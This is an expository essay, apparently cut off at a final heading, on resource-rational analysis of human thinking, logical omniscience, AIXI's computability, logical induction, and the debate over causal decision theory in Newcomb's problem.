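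## Resource-rational analysis of human thinking, 2014 to 2026

Russell and Subramanian imagined a designer looking for the best program for a given machine. Cognitive scientists have since applied this standard to the brain, which already runs some program. They assume that this program is close to the best one the brain could run, and use that assumption to work out what the program is.

Researchers hoped to explain why psychologists and computer scientists see people so differently. According to *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), psychologists are disappointed by the errors they keep finding in people's decisions, while computer scientists are inspired by how many kinds of problem people solve efficiently. Both could result from a shortage of time and memory, which forces people to rely on shortcuts that sometimes fail, but also to become good at using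 the little they have.

### The method

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed what he called rational analysis. The researcher works out which behaviour would best serve a goal in a certain environment, then checks whether people behave that way. Anderson assumed as little as possible about the limits of the mind. Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman added those limits in 2015, and named the result resource-rational analysis. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, divided it into five steps:

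1. Describe the problem that the mind is solving, and the ideal solution.
2. Specify which strategies the mind could use to approximate that solution, what they cost in time and other resources, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
3. Derive the strategy with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare it with what people do.
5. Where the two differ, revise the first or second step and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

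A researcher may stop the analysis even if people still do much worse than the model, and so can conclude that people are reasoning badly.

The third step uses the formula

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)] }, where h ranges over H_B.

Here H_B is the set of strategies brain B can carry out, u(result) is the utility of the judgment or decision that strategy h produces, and cost(h) is the value of the time and mental resources h uses. Both expectations depend on the person's environment and what she knows when she starts.

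Lieder and Griffiths derived this formula from bounded optimality, which holds that the best mind for a given brain is the one with the highest expected utility over a whole life. If that life is divided into separate decisions, time spent on one is lost to the others, so the cost in the formula is what the person could have gained by using that time elsewhere.

Lieder and Griffiths think that people don't solve the formula themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions. A shopper can compare prices without first asking whether comparing prices is the best method, so she avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. Because evolution and learning have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths expect people's strategies to be only roughly optimal. Like bounded optimality, the formula is a criterion of rightness for decision procedures.

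### One sample per choice

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why people often seem to decide after very little thought. Suppose someone is answering a long series of quiz questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, her knowledge makes one answer 70% probable and the other 30%, but she can't tell at a glance which is which. She can draw what Vul and colleagues call a sample, which means calling to mind one way things might be. Each possibility comes to mind with a frequency equal to its probability.

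If she could draw unlimited samples, she would always find the more probable answer and be right 70% of the time. If she goes by a single sample, she will give the more probable answer only 70% of the time, and her chance of being right is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she draws three samples and follows the majority, she will give the more probable answer with a probability of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Her chance of being right is then

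0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.614.

So the two extra samples improve her chances by only 3.4 percentage points. Suppose a sample takes one second, giving an answer takes ten, and a right answer earns $1. In 1,000 seconds she can expect the following.

| Samples per question | Chance of being right | Questions answered | Winnings if errors are free | Winnings if an error costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
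| 0 | 50% | 100 | $50.0 | $0 |
| 1 | 58% | 90.9 | $52.7 | $14.5 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 76.9 | $47.2 | $17.5 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 66.7 | $42.3 | $18.0 |

If there is no penalty for errors, she does best with one sample. At $52.7 per 1,000 seconds, a second of her time is worth about 5.3 cents. The first sample takes a second and raises the expected value of an answer by 8 cents. The next two samples add only 3.4 cents and take two seconds, worth 10.5 cents.

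One sample earns more than three unless answering takes at least about 34 times as long as drawing a sample. If answering takes less than 6.25 times as long, guessing blindly earns more. The result depends heavily on there being no penalty for errors. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, three samples beat one once answering takes about 3.8 times as long as drawing a sample.

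Vul and colleagues found that extra samples help most when the more probable answer has a probability of about 70%, which makes this a hard case for their argument that very few samples are often enough. If every probability is equally likely, a blind guess is right 50% of the time, one sample gives 66.7%, three give 70%, and unlimited samples give 75%. On this assumption, and if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, they found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Strategies that stop as soon as the samples clearly favour one answer do a little better, but they too use very few samples.

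Vul and colleagues extended their calculation of the best number of samples to choices among as many as 32 options. People's response time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Earlier theorists had derived this pattern by assuming that people try to keep their accuracy constant. Vul and colleagues derived it from the best number of samples instead. In their model, accuracy falls as the number of options grows, as it does in experiments that let people choose how long to take.

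The calculation includes the time taken to draw samples but not the work of acquiring the beliefs they are drawn from. Six variables can be causally connected in more than three million ways, and sampling one of them in proportion to its probability is already difficult. Vul and colleagues assume that people can do it. They also assume that the time saved on one decision goes into another of equal value, which is true of the quiz but not of someone with only one important decision to make.

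### Do people decide this way?

Good evidence suggests that people behave as if they were sampling. Goodman and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which more than 100 participants learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test items. The participants' average answers almost exactly matched those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability. Their individual answers did not, and each participant seemed to have settled on one rule or a few. In another study, people estimated a cake's total baking time after being told it had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to ideal, and the guesses varied about as much as the possible baking times do.

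To test whether sampling so little is worthwhile, Vul and colleagues turned to experiments in which participants repeatedly choose between two options, such as two levers, that pay off at different rates. If one lever pays 70% of the time, people often choose it on about 70% of trials, although they would win more by always choosing it. This amounts to deciding by one sample. From 25 such studies, Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples per choice would produce the participants' behaviour. They calculated each study's stakes as the extra money a player could expect from always choosing the better option instead of choosing each option in proportion to how often it pays. People seemed to use more samples where more money was at stake (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

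Anyone who thinks that people are simply careless would also expect them to take more care over larger sums. The comparison leaves out how long a sample takes, so it can't show that people draw the best number of samples. Limited time is a weaker excuse with the levers than in the quiz, because if the same lever stays better throughout, a player who has worked out which it is can keep choosing it without further thought.

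A more direct test is to change the costs and see whether people change their strategies. Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Goodman did this in 2018 with the anchoring bias, which is people's tendency to give estimates too close to the first number they consider. In their model, a person starts from that number and adjusts it step by step, making the number of adjustments that maximizes expected reward minus the opportunity cost of time. The model therefore predicts that people will stop sooner when the cost of time is higher and later when the cost of error is higher. In two experiments, the researchers varied the two costs independently, and participants adjusted their estimates as predicted, whether they had thought of the first number themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. These results are evidence that people respond to the costs in the right direction, though the response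 could still be much too small.

Planning several moves ahead is harder to model, because one thought may be useful only if others follow it. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) treats planning as a decision problem of its own. The states are the planner's beliefs, and the available acts are computations, each with a penalty. The planner can also stop and receive the expected value of acting on her current beliefs. A computer can search for the best policy in this problem, considering policies that include thoughts useful only in combination.

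In 2022, Frederick Callaway and colleagues compared such optimal strategies with human planning. Participants used a mouse to uncover information while they planned, and the researchers recorded what they looked at and in what order. Familiar shortcuts, such as always exploring the most promising path first, were nearly optimal in some environments and poor in others. People changed their planning to suit the environment, and the optimal model described them better than any single shortcut. They also departed from the model systematically, and Callaway and colleagues suggested that this might be due to further mental limits not yet identified.

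The same methods can also be used to give advice. Lieder and Griffiths recommend teaching people simple strategies that suit their limited resources, instead of training them in logic and probability theory. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, a 2026 book by Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, gives examples of using the approach to improve people's decisions as well as explain them. The adviser has to know the person's limits because, as Lieder and Griffiths note, a memory strategy designed for someone who can keep seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can keep only four.

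### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

The second step of the method gives researchers a lot of freedom. In the quiz where errors carry no penalty, the best number of samples is zero (a blind guess) if answering takes five times as long as drawing a sample, one if it takes ten times as long, and three if it takes forty times as long. A researcher who doesn't know how long a sample takes can pick the duration that makes a participant's behaviour optimal.

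However much effort the researcher assumes thinking takes, always giving the less probable answer would not be resource-rational, because a blind guess takes no thought and is right more often. But the researcher can also change H_B, the set of strategies the brain can carry out. If this set contains only the strategy the person uses, that strategy is the best by definition. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected that in the limit the claim that people are optimal is meaningless, since the brain's architecture constrains everything the brain does.

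Lieder and Griffiths warned that careless assumptions about mental limits could lead researchers to explain away behaviour that really is irrational. They thought researchers should ideally measure the limits independently, for example by testing working memory or the speed of simple operations. If researchers have to estimate the limits from the behaviour itself, they should test the model on behaviour they did not use to build it. Lieder and Griffiths admitted that independent measurements are difficult, and that their models can therefore be hard to refute in practice.

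Critics proposed stricter rules for choosing which limits to assume. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that researchers assume limited time when they study decisions, limited storage when they study memory, and limited effort when they study language. They proposed a single limit for every field, the amount of information that a mental process can transmit. Lieder and Griffiths replied that this suits some limits but not all, because a shortage of time is different from a small memory. Cvetomir Dimov suggested taking the limits from a general model of the mind that already accounts for behaviour in hundreds of tasks. The philosopher Thomas Icard, in *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), argued for a notion of rationality for limited agents that has independent support, and illustrated it with costs inspired by thermodynamics. A researcher who takes a cost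 from physics has not invented it to fit the data, though she would still have to show that it limits people's thinking.

Dimov also suggested that researchers could assume people's strategies are optimal and work backwards to find which limits would make those strategies optimal. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that this helps to identify the limits. But a researcher who finds the limits this way can't then use them to show that people are optimal, because she assumed that at the start.

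However, one can use the assumption without believing it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, compares the method to research on gravity after Newton. Astronomers calculated how the planets would move if certain forces were at work, and looked for differences between the calculated and observed orbits. Each difference pointed to something they had left out, and including it revealed smaller differences. Fleig-Goldstein argues that an optimal model likewise reveals differences between ideal and actual behaviour, and that tracing these to their sources provides evidence about how the mind works.

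In 1846 astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, looked where it should be, and found Neptune. They explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but the planet they predicted did not exist, and the irregularity arose because Newton's theory was slightly wrong. Similarly, the unidentified limits that Callaway and colleagues suggested may exist, or their model may be wrong.

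Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments that ask people to judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and reward them for answering both quickly and accurately. Comparison with the optimal model suggests that people spend too long gathering information before they answer, which is evidence against both optimality and the common view that people decide too hastily. A researcher could make the same behaviour optimal by supposing that participants dislike errors more than the payments imply. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as representing the costs of thinking in the agent's utility function. That is convenient for modelling, but it makes a measured limit look the same as a preference that the researcher has assumed. The supposition about errors would need separate support, such as evidence that people pay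 to avoid errors in another task.

### Does a good strategy excuse a bad choice?

Lieder and Griffiths wrote that they did not intend resource rationality as a new standard for assessing human judgments, but elsewhere in the same article they called it a more realistic normative standard. In a commentary on the article, Matteo Colombo asked why anyone ought to meet this standard and what would count as an error by it. Lieder and Griffiths replied that its authority comes from expected utility theory, since a resource-rational mind is the one that does best for the agent over the long run, given the agent's capabilities. They added that Colombo had misread the standard as saying how rational agents ought to act, when they meant it to define rational mental mechanisms.

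With this correction, the standard can justify a strategy without implying that every answer it produces is right. Suppose that wrong answers in the quiz carry no penalty and that the player's best strategy is to use one sample per question. On 30% of questions, she will give the less probable answer, which is worth 30 cents when the other is worth 70. The formula still supports her method because it compares strategies.

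One could reply that her answer was right by the evidence she had, because the one possibility she called to mind favoured it. This depends on what counts as her evidence, since everything she knows, taken together, favours the other answer. Spencer and Wells's firefighter, who has lost her notes, likewise has beliefs that determine which door is best but cannot tell which it is. The player made no mistake if she is judged only by what she had in mind, but if she is judged by all her beliefs, she made one of a kind that she lacked the resources to avoid on every question.

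Lieder and Griffiths proposed redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality rather than from logic, probability theory or expected utility theory. On this definition, the player isn't biased. Thorstad, in *Inquiry under bounds* (2024), describes blaming the agent and blaming the theory as the two usual reactions when people violate those older standards. He assesses deliberation and choice separately, so neither reaction is necessary in the player's case. She can deliberate well and still choose badly by a theory that remains correct.

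Davis and Marcus listed errors that seem harder to excuse, such as driving drunk, dying while taking selfies in dangerous places, and forgetting to pull a parachute's ripcord. Lieder and Griffiths answered that even a resource-rational person will sometimes think too little and sometimes too much, because always deciding correctly how long to think would itself take too much thought. The standard concerns average performance over all the situations a person might face, so a few disasters or successes don't show whether people meet it.

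This reply does not apply to another of their examples. Ordinary people can train themselves to remember long lists by techniques such as picturing each item at a place along a familiar route, so their brains can carry out a better strategy than the one they normally use. The training takes time and may not be worthwhile for someone who seldom has to memorize a list. But researchers could measure whether it is worth the time, and until they do, they have no grounds for calling the ordinary strategy the best available.

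Lieder and Griffiths suggested that human memory might be close to optimal for the environments in which it evolved, where finding one's way and dealing with other people mattered more than remembering a ten-digit number. This may well explain why people forget such numbers, but it is a weaker defence of their rationality. Expected utility theory concerns what a person can expect from her options now, and her ancestors' environment affects that only through the abilities it left her with. Icard, in *Resource Rationality*, gives the theory two roles, as a framework for assessing people and as a source of hypotheses about how their minds work. The present environment is the right one for assessing people, and the past environment is the right one for forming hypotheses about their minds. So a traveller's memory may be the best that evolution could have produced, but she would still be wrong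 to rely on it for her passport number when she could write the number down.

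## Whether a standard that no computer can meet still applies, 1967 to 2026

Resource-rational analysis compares a person's thinking with the best that her brain could do, but probability theory doesn't take the brain's limits into account. One of its axioms gives a probability of 1 to every proposition that is true in all possible cases, which includes every logical truth. So anyone whose degrees of belief obey the axioms is certain of every logical truth, however complicated. She is also at least as confident of a proposition as she is of anything that implies it. If she is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, she is therefore certain of all their theorems, including those nobody has proved. This requirement, which philosophers call logical omniscience, is why expected utility theory implies that Savage's bettor should bet on the correct digit of π.

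The philosopher Ian Hacking responded to Savage in 1967 by weakening the axiom so that a person has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is one. She may then give an unproven theorem a probability of 50%, as most people would, according to *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of a book on degrees of rationality. But Hacking's version also excuses someone who could check a short formula in a minute and doesn't.

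No computer can meet the requirement either. Suppose a program gave every sentence of arithmetic a probability, obeyed the axioms of probability throughout, and was certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Someone could then go through the sentences one by one, accepting each sentence or its negation, whichever the program makes more probable given those already accepted. The accepted sentences would never contradict the axioms, because the program gives contradictions a probability of 0. Every sentence would eventually be settled, but logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can settle every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms.

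### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed a similar ideal in 2000 for agents that start out knowing almost nothing about their surroundings. He called it AIXI. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, explain, the agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent performs an act a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. The agent wants as much reward as possible over its lifetime of m steps. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment ν has a weight w_ν, and environments that short programs can generate get more weight. Adding them up gives the probability of a series of percepts, given a series of acts:

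ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m) = Σ w_ν × ν(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m)

AIXI then chooses the act

a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_1…e_m | a_1…a_m)

where argmax and each max range over the acts available at steps t to m, and each sum ranges over the percepts that might follow. An agent that lives for ever also discounts later rewards, so that the total stays finite.

Suppose AIXI had only two environments to consider, each with a weight of one half, and two lever pulls left. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments. The uncertain lever always gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If AIXI pulls the uncertain lever first, the result will show which environment it is in, and it can switch to the safe lever if the reward is 0. Its expected total reward is therefore 0.5 × (1 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.3, compared with 1.2 for pulling the safe lever twice. AIXI therefore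 pulls the uncertain lever first, although it would choose the safe one if it had only one pull left.

Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI's choices. Suppose one did. Another program could then generate an environment that runs the first program to predict AIXI's actions. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes the predicted actions, and 1 at every later step once it deviates. AIXI initially gives this environment some weight w and never lowers it, because everything AIXI observes matches what the environment would produce. Deviating is therefore always worth at least w to AIXI (with rewards averaged so that values lie between 0 and 1). But AIXI also learns from experience to expect almost no reward if it keeps taking the predicted actions. Once that expectation falls below w, AIXI should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program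 computes its choices.

Leike and Hutter also ask whether a computer could at least approximate AIXI. A function is limit computable if some program gives provisional answers that get as close as one likes to the right one, although nobody may be able to tell how close they are at any moment. Leike and Hutter think an ideal that is not limit computable is useless for guiding practical research. AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, as Hutter first defined it, is not limit computable for at least some ways of assigning the weights.

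Part of the trouble is that AIXI has to find out whether two acts are exactly equally good, which is harder than finding the better of two unequal ones. The original definition also counts only rewards in futures that go on for ever. Suppose one act earns a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another earns 0.01 and the environment continues for ever with no further reward. An agent that uses the original definition takes the 0.01, even if it knows both outcomes. Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward and accept any act whose value is within a small margin of the best. With these two changes, a limit-computable version exists, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

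This is a weak approximation. For some ways of assigning the weights, no program can always stay within a ninth of the best possible value. A program that has to act by a deadline must use its provisional answer, which may still be bad.

### Applying the standard anyway

Bales's distinction between criteria and procedures suggests that whether a computer can meet the ideal has no bearing on whether the ideal is correct. Several philosophers take a similar view of logical omniscience. David Christensen defended logical omniscience in 2004 as part of an ideal that people can't attain. Smithies argues in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* (2015) that rationality requires it, and that this requirement is compatible with how people ordinarily judge each other's thinking.

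In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr argues that the ideal applies to ordinary people because of what "ought" means. What someone ought to do is the best of the open possibilities, and which possibilities are open depends on the facts held fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00. She ought to return them by then. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, but only the second holds her lateness fixed. Similarly, a person ought never to forget her evidence, but if she has forgotten some, her beliefs ought to fit what she remembers. On this view, Savage's bettor ought to bet on the correct digit, but given that she can't work it out in time, she ought to guess.

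If the bettor ought to know the digit, why isn't Dr. Jill irrational for not knowing which drug cures her patient? Carr gives two replies. One is that rationality may depend only on what is internal to the thinker, which the drug's effects are not. The other is that nobody could follow a rule to believe every truth. If a person is uncertain of some truth p, the rule requires her to believe both p and that she is uncertain of p, but once she believes p, she is no longer uncertain of it, so the second belief is false. These replies explain why Jill is excused, but it is less clear that they show the bettor is irrational. The digits of π are internal to her mind only in the sense that they follow from what she accepts, and whether that is enough is disputed.

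The analogy with utilitarianism is also imperfect. An agent could always perform the act that does the most good, and she may hit on it by luck, as the bettor may guess the right digit. But if minds work like programs, nobody can be logically omniscient about arithmetic even by luck, because no program can meet that standard. Since everyone fails it, the standard by itself doesn't distinguish a careful reasoner from a conspiracy theorist.

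### "Ought implies can"

Many philosophers hold that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. Cummins, Poirier and Roth, in *Epistemological strata and the rules of right reason*, take it to be uncontroversial that this applies to thinking, and argue that agents with different designs, goals and resources differ substantially in what they can do. If so, the bettor makes no error by not knowing the digit, and a standard that ignores limits on time and memory doesn't apply to her.

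It is hard to say what "can" means here. Carr remarks that in one sense she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, since her skeleton allows it and she only needs a few years of stretching. In another sense she can't, since she would fall if she tried now. Some people with the disorder somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else, and no proof will persuade them otherwise. In a clear sense they can't believe the truth, yet their belief is a standard example of irrationality. People usually treat a limited memory as an excuse and wishful thinking as a fault, though both are universal and people can reduce both with effort. Carr concludes that any line between excuses and faults is partly a matter of convention or context.

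If every limit on a reasoner excused its errors, no reasoning would count as bad. A computer program, for example, can produce only one output once its code and input are fixed, so it would always be excused. Bounded optimality avoids this by holding the machine fixed and letting the program vary. This distinction makes sense for a designer, who chooses the program but has to work with the machine she has. It is harder to draw for a person, because training changes her brain as well as her methods.

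### Is it better to be closer?

A standard that no one can meet may still rank the options that fall short of it. Lyle Zynda compared coherence, meaning agreement with the axioms of probability, to a specification for a cylindrical part. No lathe can make a perfect cylinder, but a part closer to the specification is still better. Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

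Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. One common measure of inaccuracy counts a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, squares the distance of each degree of belief from the truth, and adds the results. Her inaccuracy is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. The nearest coherent beliefs are 50% and 50%, with an inaccuracy of 0.50. If she moves only halfway there, to 55% each, her inaccuracy falls to 0.505, so even a partial move makes her more accurate. It also reduces the money she would lose by betting on her beliefs. At 60% she would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents for certain. At 55% she would lose 10 cents.

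Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, reports proofs that, on many measures of inaccuracy, moving straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs always improves accuracy. But these proofs compare states of belief, not the methods that produce them. Using the example of a buyer comparing three cars, he argues that people must often choose between a method that makes them more coherent and one that makes them more accurate.

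| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

She might always take the cheaper car and compare safety only when the prices are equal. Or she might go by safety whenever the prices differ by less than $1,000. The first rule always ranks C above B and B above A, so her choices are consistent. The second leads her to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so her preferences are circular and therefore incoherent.

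Suppose each star is worth $1,000 to her, and she is equally likely to face each pair of cars. Then, after allowing for price, A is worth $1,100 more to her than B, and B is worth $700 more than C. The consistent rule picks the worse car from every pair and loses her $1,100, $700 or $1,800, an average of $1,200. The inconsistent rule picks the worse car only between A and C, and loses her $600 on average. So the consistent rule comes closer to the ideal in one respect but loses her twice as much.

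Her circular preferences expose her to exploitation. A trader could charge her $50 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, leaving her with her first car and $150 poorer. But he would have to complete this cycle four times per purchase to cancel the advantage of the inconsistent rule.

A buyer who weighed each star against each dollar would be consistent and choose the better car every time. The example therefore doesn't show that the ideal is wrong, but it does show that someone who can't weigh everything may do worse by achieving only one part of the ideal. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, similarly concludes that the rules ideal agents use to form new degrees of belief don't always give non-ideal agents the best results.

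Carr agrees that the second-best state need not be the one closest to the best. She discusses an imaginary man who goes in one step from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, and an ideal reasoner could make it, but most people would call his belief a lucky guess. So the ideal can't serve as a general guide to improvement without an account of which partial improvements are worth making. The person with two beliefs about rain can easily see that one is the negation of the other. When the logical relations are harder to see, she may not be able to find the nearest coherent beliefs.

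### Logical induction

Other researchers looked for a standard that a computer could meet. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a program that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities every day while another process slowly proves theorems. A shorter account by Garrabrant and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains the standard by comparing the program to a stock market. Each sentence is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the program gives a sentence a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents.

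The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it over time. A trader is efficient if a computer can carry out its strategy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

If the program prices a new sentence and its negation at 60 cents each every day, a trader can sell both shares for $1.20 and owe only $1. The trader gains 20 cents a day forever, and the program fails the test. Or suppose that each day the program gives a 50% probability to the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who sells the shares at 50 cents will gain an average of about 40 cents on each. To stop such traders, the program has to lower its price to about 10 cents, unless it finds a better way to predict the digits. It therefore learns to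 give Savage's bettor sensible odds long before it could compute the digit she is betting on.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. They also proved that any logical inductor learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood in sentences, often long before it could check the sentences, as long as a polynomial-time program can write the patterns down. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

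Some sentences can't be proved or refuted, and a share that paid out only on a proof would merely measure whether a sentence is provable. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what has been proved so far. An unprovable sentence can therefore keep a probability above 0, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 in the long run.

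Logical induction thus approximates the ideal of probability theory instead of replacing it. The program's probabilities obey the axioms in the limit but may violate them on any particular day. The theory sets no date by which they must be reasonable. A program that gave absurd probabilities for the first billion days could still pass the test, since traders would have made only a finite profit from it. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no effective estimates of how much computation it needs for a task.

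### Bounded inductive rationality

Logical induction is about belief. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard for choice, without assuming that the agent knows every relevant mathematical truth. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. A hypothesis recommends options and predicts their rewards. Roughly, the agent meets the standard if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict.

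Oesterheld and colleagues give up logical omniscience partly because of the computation it requires and partly because it leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent, as the environment that defeats AIXI does. Suppose option A pays $1, and option B pays $2 if a program that computes the agent's own choice returns A, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what the program returns. If the program returns A, B pays more, and if it returns B, A pays more. The agent should therefore choose the option that the program doesn't return, but if the agent does so, the program hasn't computed the agent's choice.

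An agent that meets the new standard avoids this problem. One hypothesis recommends B and predicts a payoff of $2. Whenever the agent tests it, the program returns B and the agent gets nothing, so the prediction is wrong every time. Another hypothesis recommends A and correctly predicts $1. The agent settles on A and tests B more and more rarely.

The same approach applies to games, in which other players try to predict the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies on which their agents can converge. Folk theorems show, roughly, that players who meet repeatedly can settle on any outcome that gives each of them more than he could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects staying silent is one such outcome, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that two of these agents will reach it.

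Bounded inductive rationality departs further from the ideal of perfect calculation than logical induction does. It doesn't require the agent's beliefs to approach coherence, and it tests hypotheses only by whether the agent got the rewards they predicted when it tried them. But both standards apply to an endless series of choices, not to any single one, so Savage's bettor violates neither if she names the wrong digit of π once. To call that bet a mistake, a theorist still needs a standard that a single bet can fail, such as logical omniscience or a rule about how much computing the prize was worth.

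## Whether causal decision theory recommends itself, 1978 to 2015

Limits on time and memory explain how people can do badly by a standard they accept, but they don't explain what happens in Newcomb's problem. There, causal decision theorists get the arithmetic right, take both boxes, and usually leave with $1,000, while most one-boxers leave with $1 million. One-boxers ask why causal decision theorists aren't rich if they're so smart.

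Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped develop causal decision theory, answered in 1978 that if a good predictor pays people for irrational choices, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis (1981) agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, pointing out that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in their box when they chose. He preferred the word "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the choice brings about the payment.

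Lewis concluded with regret that one-boxers don't have to accept this answer. He imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave a million exactly when she expects the agent to choose irrationally by the evidential standard. If taking one box is irrational, then taking it is strong evidence of a million, which makes it rational. The same reasoning applies to taking both boxes. Nobody could carry out this policy with an agent who knew about it, so an evidential decision theorist can consistently deny that anyone can expect to get rich by choosing irrationally. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

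Two-boxers also looked for cases in which evidential decision theorists end up poor. In Gibbard and Harper's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and followers of both theories take both boxes and tend to get $1,000. Frank Arntzenius (2008) gave a baseball example in which evidential decision theorists do worse than causal ones, and Meacham retells it in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because that bet pays more if she will win and costs less if she will lose. Over ten games she can expect to lose $7. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor,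 always bets on the Yankees, and can expect to gain $7.

Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any pair of theories, one does better on average than the other in some cases. If so, comparing riches in a single problem can't settle which theory is right.

### Choosing a way of choosing

James Joyce gave a more conciliatory answer on behalf of two-boxers, in a passage that Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* quotes. Rachel takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it, asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thought Rachel should say yes, since being that type would have made her rich. But that is a wish for the options Irene had, and Rachel can have it and still think Irene should have taken the $1,000 too.

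If Rachel wishes she were another type, she may have reason to become one when she has the chance. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so one can apply a decision theory to it. Suppose that Rachel can settle her disposition before the predictor studies her, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Her disposition will then influence the contents of the opaque box, so causal decision theory counts that influence. Becoming a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer is worth $11,000. Evidential decision theory assigns the same values to the two acts, but here the figures measure causal effects. By causal decision theory, Rachel should therefore pay up to $979,000 for training that reliably turns her into a one-boxer. Once the predictor has studied her, becoming a one-boxer would only lose her $1,000, so she should refuse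 the training even if it is free.

In Arbital's example of the change, a causal decision theorist might pay an armed assistant $100 before the predictor arrives to threaten to shoot her if she takes the transparent box. After the predictor has left, if she unexpectedly gets the opportunity, she will pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Arbital calls this dynamic inconsistency and treats it as a defect. Rachel could reply that she wants money just as much at both times, and that only the first payment could influence what is in the box.

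Causal decision theorists can therefore say, as Parfit said of the self-interest theory, that it can be right to acquire a disposition to act wrongly. Greene explains the disagreement by comparing decision theorists to pharmacists testing a drug. If the experiment varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. If it varies the theory that people follow when the predictor studies them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's view one-boxers need not reject causal reasoning. They only have to hold that the experiment should test theories rather than single acts.

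### Satan's Apple

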